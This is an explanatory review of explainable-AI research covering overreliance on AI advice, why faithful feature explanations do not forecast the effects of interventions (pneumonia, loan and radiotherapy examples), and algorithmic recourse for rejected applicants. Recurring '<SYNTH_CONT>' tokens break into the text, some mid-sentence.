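*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke et al., 2022) provides a better test because it deliberately varied how much effort it took to check the AI's answer. Participants chose which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the suggested path highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

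In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path had no detectable effect on over-reliance. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this difference to effort. A small maze takes little effort to solve, so a highlighted path saves almost none. A large maze takes so much effort that people without a path tend to accept the suggestion, but following a highlighted path is still fairly easy.

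The researchers then replaced the highlighted path with written directions, such as "left, up, right". The directions contained the same information but took more work to check, and people over-relied more than they had with the path. People given the directions did no better than people who saw no explanation. A version that was easier to check, in which the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, eliminated over-reliance, although only 15 people tried it.

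People also checked more when they had more to gain. In an experiment with 114 participants, a bonus of 50 cents per correct maze led to less over-reliance than a bonus of one cent. Over-reliance is therefore at least partly a choice about how much effort to make. Laboratory studies with low stakes may exaggerate it, although a busy doctor, who has more at stake, also has less time to check.

Designers can also push people to think, for instance by making them wait before an explanation appears. Raees and Papangelis list these measures among those that improved appropriate reliance. But Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment in which these measures made people follow fewer right outputs as well as fewer wrong ones. Persuasive explanations have the opposite problem, because they make people follow more of both.

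The maze experiments support the argument that explanations help when they make a model's answer easier to check, but the conditions were favourable. Users could confirm the exit by following the path, and every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake. A doctor can't confirm a diagnosis from a heatmap over an X-ray, and the heatmap may look sensible even when the diagnosis is wrong.

### Checking a language model's answers

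A language model's explanation of a factual answer usually consists of supporting details. These may not reflect how the model reached the answer, but that matters less to someone deciding whether to believe the answer than whether she can check the details. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested such explanations on 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no or either-or questions with the help of prepared responses, half of which were wrong. The responses came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

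The table shows how often people followed right and wrong answers. The last column averages their accuracy over the two halves.

| Response | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. Sources made them follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as the argument from ease of checking predicts. People followed so many wrong answers because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong on their own, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

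Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did help readers, by accident, because they contradicted themselves. One response said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put the share at about half. People followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. A more capable model that contradicted itself less often would give readers fewer chances to notice its remaining errors.

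People still followed more than two-thirds of the wrong answers that came with sources, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When the answer was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Part of that difference may reflect who chose to click. The links also led to real and mostly accurate pages, which a chatbot's links don't always do.

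### Answers nobody can check yet

No explanation, however faithful, can let people check a forecast before the outcome is known. People can look up a fact about Brazil today, but whether a borrower will repay is not settled when the lender decides, and it depends partly on events that no feature records. Fok and Weld make the same point about predicting whether someone will reoffend.

A loan officer can use an explanation to check whether the model had the right facts. Suppose an applicant earns $105,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, but a clerk enters her salary as $15,000. The formula returns 15,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 140,000, and the lender refuses her. If the explanation lists the salary beside its contribution, the officer can compare it with a payslip. With the correct salary, the score is 230,000 and the applicant gets the loan. The check takes a minute or two, but the officer still doesn't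 know whether the applicant will repay.

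## Why the reasons for an output do not forecast an action's effect

Suppose a model forecasts loan repayment accurately, and a faithful explanation shows that low bank balances account for its worst scores. Even if the model and the explanation contain no errors, raising people's balances might not get more loans repaid.

### Observing and intervening

The argument has four premises.

1. An explanation of an output describes the model that produced it.
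2. A model trained on past cases estimates P(Y | X), which is how often the outcome Y occurs among cases with features X, as long as people go on treating such cases as they did in the past.
3. The result of an action a is P(Y | do(a), X), which is how often Y would occur among the same cases if someone did a.
4. These two probabilities can differ.

A faithful explanation can lead to a false forecast of what an action would do. People who act on an explanation usually compare two kinds of case, such as borrowers with high and low balances, and assume that turning one kind into the other would produce the difference in their outcomes. This assumption is sometimes correct, but the explanation doesn't contain the information needed to tell when.

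Changing a feature that a model uses to predict an outcome does not change the outcome if the feature is an effect of it. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, give the example of a teacher who uses students' grades to estimate how many hours they studied. The estimates may be good, because studying raises grades. But giving a student a few extra points does not change how many hours the student studied.

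The reasons for an output also fail to predict an action's effect if the feature and the outcome share a cause. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. It gave one patient a 93% chance of returning, and the six features that added most to her score were all drugs. Most treated cancer, and one treated the nausea that chemotherapy causes. A cancer that responds badly to treatment leads to both more drugs and more hospital stays. Withholding the nausea drug would lower her score without making her healthier.

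Finally, the assumption can fail because of how people treated past cases. If doctors gave one group of patients better care, the records show how that group fared with that care, but not how it would fare without it.

In an invented example, a lender has records of 1,000 borrowers, half of whom had steady jobs. Among those with steady jobs, 90% repaid, compared with 50% of the others. Within each group, bank balance made no difference to repayment, but borrowers with steady jobs were more likely to have at least $30,000 in the bank.

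| | Borrowers | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job, high balance | 400 | 360 |
| Steady job, low balance | 100 | 90 |
| No steady job, high balance | 100 | 50 |
| No steady job, low balance | 400 | 200 |

A model that uses only the balance returns 410/500 = 82% for borrowers with high balances and 290/500 = 58% for the rest. Both outputs are accurate, and the balance fully explains the difference between them. If a charity tops up every low balance to $30,000, nobody's job changes, so 290 of those 500 people still repay. The top-up has no effect on the repayment rate, though the explanation might suggest it would rise from 58% to 82%.

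### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. The aim was both to save money and to keep low-risk patients safer, since, as Caruana and colleagues point out, hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features. A third method was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

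Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than others in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the care was so effective. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher. The model had estimated P(death | asthma) for patients who mostly received intensive care, but doctors deciding whether to send such patients home needed P(death | do(send home), asthma), the risk of death if they were sent home.

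Testing the models on new patients from the same hospitals couldn't have exposed this, because the new patients with asthma had also received intensive care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* notes that the neural network was accurate on test data.

The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew several ways to correct it, but they worried because they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received especially aggressive treatment, and a network might then have recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but let them change its weight by hand.

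Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients, 10.9% of whom had died. They trained a generalized additive model with one curve per feature and ten terms for pairs of features. People can read the whole model, and its AUC of 0.857 was the highest of the five models compared. In this model, too, asthma lowered the predicted risk of death.

The explanation "this patient's score is lower because she has asthma" is completely faithful, because the asthma term is part of the model and anyone can look at it. But a hospital that gave her less care because of that explanation would have taken away the treatment that had kept patients like her alive. Rudin's objection to black boxes, that explanations of them are partly false, doesn't apply here, because the danger comes from a true explanation of an accurate model.

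Because doctors could read the model, they could spot the asthma term and delete it or redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which the original project had missed. They suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care, but would have to investigate further to find out.

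People recognized the asthma term as a problem because they already knew that asthma is bad for the lungs. They would probably have accepted a term with the same kind of origin if it had looked sensible. Repairing the term also depends on outside knowledge. Deleting it treats asthma as irrelevant, and redrawing it replaces the data with an expert's judgment. Neither is an estimate of how many patients with asthma would die at home.

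Caruana and colleagues warn that people may be tempted to interpret such models causally because the models are so easy to read. They point out that some of the curves would change if an analyst added or removed other features and retrained the model, because the features are correlated.

Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the original model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care hospitals already give, which is what P(Y | X) describes. A doctor deciding whether to change that care needs to know how many would die if it changed.

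### Recommending a penthouse

People often confuse a feature's contribution to an output with the effect of changing that feature. Four participants in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) took the sign and size of a feature's contribution as evidence of which way to change it. Researchers make similar mistakes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that published applied papers have used attributions to claim that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon", which no standard attribution method can show without strong extra assumptions.

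In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether explanations cause such mistakes. Across two experiments, 364 participants considered nine factors when advising a friend who wanted a higher salary. Some factors could plausibly raise a salary, such as an advanced degree or a different sector. Others had no obvious connection with it, such as owning an office plant. The rest were more likely to be results of a high salary, such as expensive haircuts, frequent skiing and renting a penthouse.

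The first experiment divided 93 people into three groups. One group heard nothing about AI. The second learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third also received a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had rented a penthouse. For each factor, everyone rated from 0 to 100 whether they expected people with it to earn more, how confident they were, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it to try to raise his salary.

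People who saw the explanations recommended acting on the factors more strongly than either of the other groups did (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). But they didn't rate the factors as better predictors of salary than the group that saw only the prediction did (p = 0.36). So the explanations seem to have changed what people thought would raise Tom's salary without changing how well they thought the factors predicted it. The increase appeared for most factors, but not for the degree or the sector, which people already recommended strongly without any explanation.

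The effect was fairly small, and Tešić and Hahn judged that the first experiment had too few participants to measure it well. They repeated the experiment with 271 people and warned half of them. For those who saw explanations, the warning said that AI systems learn correlations, that the explanations described correlations too, and that the factors might not cause higher salaries. Without the warning, the explanations again led to stronger recommendations than the prediction alone, but with the warning they did not.

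In the second experiment, merely learning which factors the system used and what it predicted also made people recommend the actions more, and the warning didn't fully undo this. In Tešić and Hahn's appendix, people who had both explanations and a warning still differed from those who hadn't heard of an AI system (p = 0.002 when both groups had a warning). The warning appears to cancel the added effect of the counterfactual, but not the impression that a factor must matter because an AI system uses it.

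These recommendations were hypothetical, and advising an imaginary friend to rent a penthouse has no consequences. People might think more carefully about real decisions. But the subject was familiar, and most people have good intuitions about what raises a salary. Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large on subjects people know less about, which would include the subjects of most medical and financial models.

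### What investors and property professionals learned

People can keep the beliefs they form from explanations even after they stop seeing the explanations. In *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023), 607 laypeople played a lending game. In each round, a player could keep 10 units of money or invest them with a real borrower from an earlier study. If the borrower repaid, the money doubled, and otherwise the player lost it. Players saw ten of the borrower's traits, such as patience and competitiveness.

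The players first made decisions on ten borrowers without help. They then made 20 decisions with an AI system's output, and about half of the players also saw LIME explanations. Finally, they decided on the original ten borrowers again without help. The table shows how often they made the choice that earned them more.

| | Before | With the system | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output alone | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
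| Output with LIME | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The explanations showed that competitiveness counted heavily against a borrower. Players had already tended to think so, and now they gave it too much weight. When the system predicted that a very competitive borrower would repay, players with explanations refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for players without them. The system's output already accounted for competitiveness, so these players in effect counted it twice. They kept giving it more weight after they stopped seeing explanations. Players who saw only outputs showed no lasting change in how they weighed the traits.

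Players didn't absorb everything in the explanations. At first they relied most on how agreeable a borrower was, a trait LIME gave almost no weight. They relied on it 45% less while they could see the explanations, then went back to their old habit.

In a second study, 153 property professionals estimated the price per square metre of German apartments. The apartments differed only in their city, whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. Before and afterwards, the professionals stated how much they thought each characteristic contributed to the price. Bauer and colleagues modelled the change as a weighted average:

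later belief = a × earlier belief + (1 − a) × explanation

People who saw SHAP values shifted about a quarter of the weight from their earlier beliefs to the explanation. Their beliefs changed by €299 on average, compared with about €166 for people who had no help or saw only the model's outputs. SHAP values had about 50% more influence when they agreed with the direction of a person's earlier belief, but this difference disappeared when the person wasn't confident in that belief. Bauer and colleagues also report that the changed beliefs carried over to related tasks, which they tested by asking people to price an apartment in Chemnitz, an eastern city with a very different housing market.

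The professionals stated what each characteristic contributed to a price, and nobody asked them how changing it would affect the price. So the study shows that explanations alter experts' beliefs about the world, but doesn't establish that those beliefs were causal. Whether they were causal hardly matters for estimating a price, but it matters a great deal to an owner deciding whether to pay for a balcony, because apartments with balconies may cost more for other reasons, such as being newer.

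### When an explanation can support a causal claim

One might object that all this proves too much, because scientists do learn about causes from records of past cases. Zhao and Hastie show that a partial dependence curve can support a causal conclusion under the right conditions. Averaging the model's outputs with one feature set to the same value for everyone has the same form as the back-door adjustment, a formula the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating the effect of an intervention:

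E[Y | do(s)] = Σ E[Y | s, c] × P(c)

Here s is the value to which someone sets the feature, and c is a combination of values of the other features. The sum covers every c and weights each by how common it is. The curve replaces the true average E[Y | s, c] with the model's output f(s, c).

Suppose the lender's model uses both job and balance to score the 1,000 borrowers. It returns 90% for people with steady jobs and 50% for the others, whatever their balance. Half the borrowers have steady jobs, so the curve for balance is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% at both high and low balances. This flat curve correctly shows that topping up balances has no effect. If the lender had never recorded jobs, the same software would draw a curve rising from 58% to 82%, and nothing in the plot would reveal the mistake.

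The curve has a causal meaning only if three conditions hold.

- The model's output is close to the true average outcome for each combination of features.
- None of the other features is an effect of the feature in question.
- The other features account for every common cause of that feature and the outcome, including causes that nobody measured.

Zhao and Hastie illustrate the condition about effects with a dataset of 398 car models. Japanese cars travel much further on a gallon than American ones, but the difference nearly disappears when the other features are held fixed. One of those features is engine size, and the American cars' engines are on average more than twice as large. A car's origin affects its engine size, so holding engine size fixed removes much of the difference an analyst may have wanted to measure.

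Adding more features doesn't always help meet the condition about common causes either. If two separate causes affect the same feature, adjusting for that feature can create a misleading association between them. An analyst therefore needs a diagram of what causes what to know which features to include.

Analysts can check how well a model fits by testing it on new cases, but to judge whether one feature is an effect of another, they need to know how the features come about. They can't rule out an unmeasured common cause from the records alone, because nobody collected the data that would show it. Zhao and Hastie write that checking the condition on common causes often takes considerable knowledge and deliberation, and that people who collect data for prediction usually neglect it. They don't count how often the conditions hold in practice.

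Researchers drew curves of house prices against air pollution for 506 areas around Boston. The curves were nearly flat until pollution reached a fairly high level, and then fell. To read this as the effect of pollution, they had to assume that pollution doesn't affect any of the other features they adjusted for, and that those features include every common cause of pollution and house prices. They say these assumptions rest only on their own judgment, and that the drop might still be due to something they hadn't adjusted for.

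Adjustment can still be much better than nothing. In the same data, prices rise with distance from the city centre, but they fall with distance when the other features are held fixed. Zhao and Hastie say that such curves shouldn't replace a randomized experiment or a carefully designed observational study, and recommend using them to suggest hypotheses for such a study to test. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) likewise treats attributions as, at best, hints for hypotheses. It adds that the assumptions behind a causal claim are often hard to satisfy in deep learning, where models take in very large numbers of inputs.

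The same reply applies to attributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a class of methods whose results have a causal meaning if the model approximates the true averages and the user has specified the correct causal diagram. The objection is therefore right that an explanation can support a forecast of an action's effect. But the causal information comes from the diagram, and a user who receives only a chart of attributions doesn't have it.

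### Accurate models that harm patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a hospital can go badly wrong if it skips these questions, uses the model, and just watches whether its forecasts stay accurate.

In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so experts advise giving it to fewer people. The hospital decides to keep it for patients with the longest expected survival and builds a model that forecasts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital has taken the treatment away from the patients who benefit most.

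To see what happens to the model's accuracy, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind and radiotherapy does nothing for those with slow-growing tumours.

| | Slow-growing: alive after six months | Fast-growing: alive after six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing treated | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model becomes better at predicting who will survive. It predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do badly, and the hospital made them do worse by acting on that prediction. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. They say it could happen in small cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores specifically to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

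The explanation in this example is unusually good. "Short expected survival, because the tumour is growing fast" is true of both the model and the disease, since fast-growing tumours are more aggressive. So an explanation can name a real cause of the outcome and still mislead a doctor about treatment. The growth rate helps explain why a patient is likely to die soon, but the doctor needs to know how much radiotherapy would change that.

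Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that whether a change in AUC is a good or bad sign depends on the circumstances. Their proof covers a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same.

| Whom the hospital now treats | Earlier practice | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | No one treated | Harmful | Beneficial |
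| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone treated | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to do well | No one treated | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone treated | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy example is in the last row. The first row shows the opposite danger. If doctors start treating high-risk patients and the treatment works, fewer of those patients have the bad outcome, so the model looks less accurate. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it even though it was saving lives. The pneumonia model resembles the second row. Sending patients with asthma home would have raised their death rate and shown that the model's forecasts for them were wrong, but only after some of them had died.

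None of this depends on the model's initial accuracy or requires extreme treatment effects. In simulations with effects of ordinary size, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

Calibration is another common check. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival, 40% survive. In the radiotherapy example, the model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance and only 20% survived after the change, so it would have failed this check. But it would also have failed if survival had risen to 60%. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it can't have made any difference, because for every group of patients, either the treatment stayed the same or the treatment had no effect. A model that improves patients'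 survival must therefore lose its calibration.

### Evidence about the effect of acting

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend measuring what happens to patients, ideally in a cluster randomized trial that randomly gives some doctors or other caregivers access to the model. If the patients of those with access do better on average, using the model helped. Comparing patients before and after a hospital introduces a model gives weaker evidence, because other policies may have changed at the same time.

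A trial of this kind measures the effect of giving doctors the model and any explanations that come with it, not the effect of acting on one particular reason. If patients do better, the trial won't show whether doctors were right to respond to a tumour's growth rate or to a history of asthma.

The alternative is to build a model that estimates the outcome under each possible treatment. For each radiotherapy patient, such a model would return two estimates instead of one.

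| | With radiotherapy | Without radiotherapy | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40% | 20% | 20 points |

This table shows that a hospital that needs to treat fewer people should stop treating the slow-growing tumours, but the hospital did the opposite. The original model contained only the first column, so no explanation of it, however detailed, could have supplied the second.

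The numbers in the second column can come from a randomized trial of the treatment, or from past records if they include similar untreated patients and cover the factors that affect both treatment and survival. In the radiotherapy example, the hospital had treated everyone, so its own records contain no untreated patients for comparison.

The pneumonia project had a similar problem. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma to intensive care, so the records contained little evidence about how such patients would do at home. Caruana and colleagues note that varying patients' care just to collect better data usually isn't ethical. Few doctors would randomly send patients with asthma and pneumonia home to measure how many die.

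## Advice to rejected applicants and what follows when they act on it

In machine learning research, recourse means the actions a rejected applicant could take to get a better decision, and researchers have written algorithms that recommend such actions. The advice may aim to describe an application that would be approved, to get the applicant approved once she acts on it, or to change the outcome that the decision is meant to predict, such as whether she would repay a loan.

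### Three formulas for advice

König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, write each aim as a search for the cheapest change that meets a condition. Let x be the applicant's current features and c the cost to her of a change. D is 1 if the lender approves her, and Y is 1 if the outcome is good. In slightly simplified notation:

- A counterfactual explanation is the profile x′ with the lowest cost c(x, x′) for which D(x′) = 1.
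- Causal recourse is the action a with the lowest cost c(x, a) for which P(D = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ r.
- Improvement-focused causal recourse is the action a with the lowest cost c(x, a) for which P(Y = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ r.

Here r is the chance of success the adviser requires, such as 90%. In the two formulas that contain do(a), D and Y are the decision and the outcome after the applicant has acted. The formula for a counterfactual explanation contains only a profile, with no action.

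### A raise that also raises savings

Karimi and colleagues use the loan example to show what an action adds. They assume that people save 30% of their salary, so each extra dollar of salary adds 30 cents to the balance:

balance = 0.3 × salary + u

The term u stands for everything else that affects a person's balance. An adviser who knows this equation can work out the effect of a raise. The refused applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, so her u is 25,000 − 22,500 = $2,500. If the adviser raises her salary to $85,000 in the equation and keeps u the same, her new balance is 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000. Her score is then 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, which is just enough.

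The counterfactual explanation gave a salary of $100,000 because it held her balance at $25,000. If she took that salary as her target, she would look for a raise of $25,000 when $10,000 would be enough. At a salary of $100,000, her balance would grow to $32,500 and her score to 262,500, far above the threshold.

However, saving 30 per cent of an extra $10,000 a year yields $3,000 only after a full year. If she reapplied in the first month of the new job, her score would be about 210,000 and the lender would refuse her again.

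Side effects can also make an action less effective than it looks. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a lender that approves people whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1 unit. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 is 0.5 short. If she spends a share α of any raise, she needs a raise of 0.5 / (1 − α) to qualify. She therefore needs a raise of 1, twice the shortfall, if she spends half of it, and no raise is enough if she spends all of it.

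Karimi and colleagues prove that making the changes listed in a counterfactual explanation is certain to produce the described profile only if none of the changed features affects any other feature. In the loan example, raising the balance to $30,000 meets this condition because savings don't affect salary. Causal recourse would therefore recommend either $5,000 more in savings or $10,000 more in salary, depending on which takes the applicant less effort.

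### Approval without repayment

Suppose a lender uses only the bank balance and approves anyone with at least $30,000. Its customers are like the 1,000 invented borrowers in the previous section, whose balances made no difference to repayment once their jobs were taken into account. Suppose also that a steady job is what causes people both to save and to repay. A refused applicant without a steady job then has these prospects:

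| Action | Chance of approval | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50% |
| A gift brings her balance to $30,000 | 100% | 50% |
| She gets a steady job | 80% | 90% |

If the adviser requires a 90% chance of success, causal recourse recommends the gift and improvement-focused recourse recommends the job. The gift gets her the loan but does not change how likely she is to default.

In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) introduced the method that targets the outcome. They call an action "gaming" if it changes only the model's decision, and "improvement" if it also changes the outcome. In one of their examples, a hospital uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. Cough drops may get an infected visitor past the model, whereas vaccination lowers the risk of infection.

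They argue against gaming because it creates a dilemma for the organisation that gives the advice. If the organisation promises to honour advice that doesn't improve the outcome, it commits itself to decisions it expects to be wrong, but if it promises nothing, people may spend effort on changes that don't count under a later model. A real improvement should count under any accurate model, whoever built it and whenever they trained it.

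They tested the methods on four simulated datasets. In one, a model predicts programming skill from causes of skill, such as a university degree, and from signs of it, such as how often someone saves changes to code on GitHub. Counterfactual explanations and causal recourse recommended only changes to the GitHub profile. On the three datasets where people could easily game the model, almost nobody who followed either method's advice improved. On the fourth, where every feature was a cause of the outcome, causal recourse improved people's outcomes only about half the time, because the model accepted anyone with at least a 50% chance of a good outcome.

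Improvement-focused recourse reliably led to better outcomes in these tests, and mostly to approval as well. There is a simple reason for the approvals. Suppose that people who follow the advice have a chance γ of a good outcome, and that the model's scores for them are right on average. Those it accepts can score at most 1 and those it rejects can score at most the threshold t, so the share it accepts must be at least

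(γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ = 95% and t = 50%, that is 90%.

Improving takes more effort than gaming the model, since earning a degree takes longer than making commits. Applicants may reasonably prefer the easier route, and König and colleagues accept that gaming can be justified when a model serves a morally questionable purpose. They also distinguish advice from grounds for complaint. Someone turned away because the model associates her country of origin with Covid might benefit from a vaccination, but she also needs an explanation that reveals the role of her origin so she can contest the decision.

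A lender could instead remove the features that people can game. But such features are often highly predictive, as symptoms are of Covid, so the model would become less accurate.

### Advice that expires when the model changes

Lenders retrain their models as new data come in, and an applicant may need a year to follow the advice. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured how often advice based on an old model fails under the new one. They trained a model on one dataset and generated advice for everyone it rejected. They then trained the same type of model on a second dataset and checked whether it would accept those applicants if they followed the advice.

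The datasets were bail records from 1978 and 1980, school records from Jordan and Kuwait, and German credit data before and after researchers corrected errors in it. The table shows the share of counterfactual explanations that failed, for four of the six model types.

| Model | Bail | Schools | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98% | 66% | 4% |
| Random forest | 0.7% | 76% | 37% |
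| Gradient boosted trees | 0.5% | 57% | 24% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Recourse sometimes failed even when both models were accurate. The old and new logistic regression models for bail were each right about 95% of the time, yet the new one rejected nearly everyone who had done what the old one required. Rawal and colleagues could test causal recourse only on the credit data, where it failed in 0% of cases for logistic regression and 96% for the random forest. The school results are the least relevant to lenders, because switching from one country's data to another's is a bigger change than a routine update and each dataset covered fewer than 130 students.

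Advice to make the smallest change that would win approval leaves no margin. If the lender requires a balance of $30,000, an applicant who saves exactly that much will no longer qualify once the threshold rises. A balance of $32,000 would survive a rise of up to $2,000, but the applicant has to save that much more. For linear models, Rawal and colleagues derive the share of advice that fails, assuming that the margins follow an exponential distribution. If the threshold moves against applicants by δ and the average margin is 1/ρ, that share is 1 − e^(−ρδ). A shift as large as the average margin would therefore cause 63% of the advice to fail.

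One response is to build in the margin deliberately. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, search for advice that still works when the model shifts against the applicant, and prove a limit on how much extra effort this safer advice can require.

Another approach is to recommend real improvement. In 2022, König and colleagues trained other models on the same data, with error rates similar to the original model's. These models were unlikely to accept people who had followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse, but they accepted people who had followed improvement-focused advice almost as often as the original model did.

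### Advice that changes the model

In these tests, the model changed for reasons unrelated to the advice. But when many applicants follow the same advice, they change the data the organisation uses to train its next model. In a 2025 paper, König and colleagues call such explanations performative, meaning that acting on them changes what they describe. Their main example is a company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for software jobs.

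1. The company trains the model on past applicants. Those with a master's degree and those with a busy GitHub profile were more often qualified.
2. The company rejects some people and tells them how to get an interview. They can take a degree, or they can make regular commits.
3. Many choose commits, since free tools generate them automatically every day. Their profiles look busy, but they have learned nothing.
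4. The company retrains its model on data that now include these people. Busy profiles no longer indicate skill, so the new model gives them less weight.
5. The people who followed the advice reapply, and the company rejects them again.

Suppose, for example, that 80 of 100 applicants with busy profiles are qualified, compared with 20 of 100 with quiet ones, and the company interviews anyone with at least a 60% chance of being qualified. If all 100 people with quiet profiles automate their commits, all 200 applicants have busy profiles, but only 100 are qualified. The chance that someone with a busy profile is qualified falls to 50%, so the new model rejects all 200, including the 100 who had busy profiles from the start.

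A degree works differently because studying teaches skills. If 80 of 100 people with degrees were qualified, and 100 more people earn one and become qualified at the same rate, people with degrees still have an 80% chance of being qualified, and the new model still accepts them.

*Your Recourse, My Loss?* studies a related problem, in which many people seek advice from one provider and one person's actions affect another's chances. A lender with money for only ten loans, for example, can't keep a promise to lend to the eleventh person who qualifies.

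König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if the retrained model accepts every profile that the original model accepted, however much of the new data comes from people who acted on advice. They assume that the retrained model is the best possible one for the new mix of data. They then prove that advice is valid if

A ⊥ Y | X

where A is the recommended action, and Y and X are the person's outcome and features after acting. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". In words, anyone who already knows an applicant's current features would learn nothing more about her qualifications from hearing what advice she followed. Automated commits fail this condition. If two applicants have equally busy profiles and one of them got hers by following advice, she is probably the less skilled.

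If no hidden factor influences several of the variables at once, the condition can fail in only two ways. The advice may be to change an effect of the outcome, such as GitHub activity, which results from skill but doesn't produce it. Less obviously, the decision or the advice may depend on such an effect, even if the advice is to change a cause.

König and colleagues give an example of the less obvious problem. Half of all applicants have a degree. Everyone also has an unrecorded level of autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but people without one are active only if they are qualified. The company therefore rejects exactly the people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity, all of whom have an autonomy of 0.55 or less.

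Suppose they all get degrees. Only the 18% between 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified, compared with 55% of the people who already had degrees. If the new degree holders make up a fifth of the new training data, the share of qualified people among active applicants with degrees drops to 43%, and the new model rejects that whole group. Getting a degree did increase skill, and some people improved, but the company had selected people whom a degree seldom helped enough to qualify.

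Advice that leaves effects alone is valid under either of two assumptions. The first is that the unrecorded influences are drawn afresh before the next decision, as someone's mood might be. The second is that they stay the same and combine with the recorded features in certain simple ways, for example by addition in a linear model. Either assumption guarantees the validity of improvement-focused recourse, but not of the other two methods.

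The experiments used five kinds of simulated data and one set of college admissions data, each with one cause and one effect. The researchers let people follow the advice, then retrained the model on data, a third of which came from those people. On the college data, acceptance among people who followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse fell by nearly 80% after retraining. Acceptance among people who followed improvement-focused recourse didn't change in any setting, including some the theory doesn't cover.

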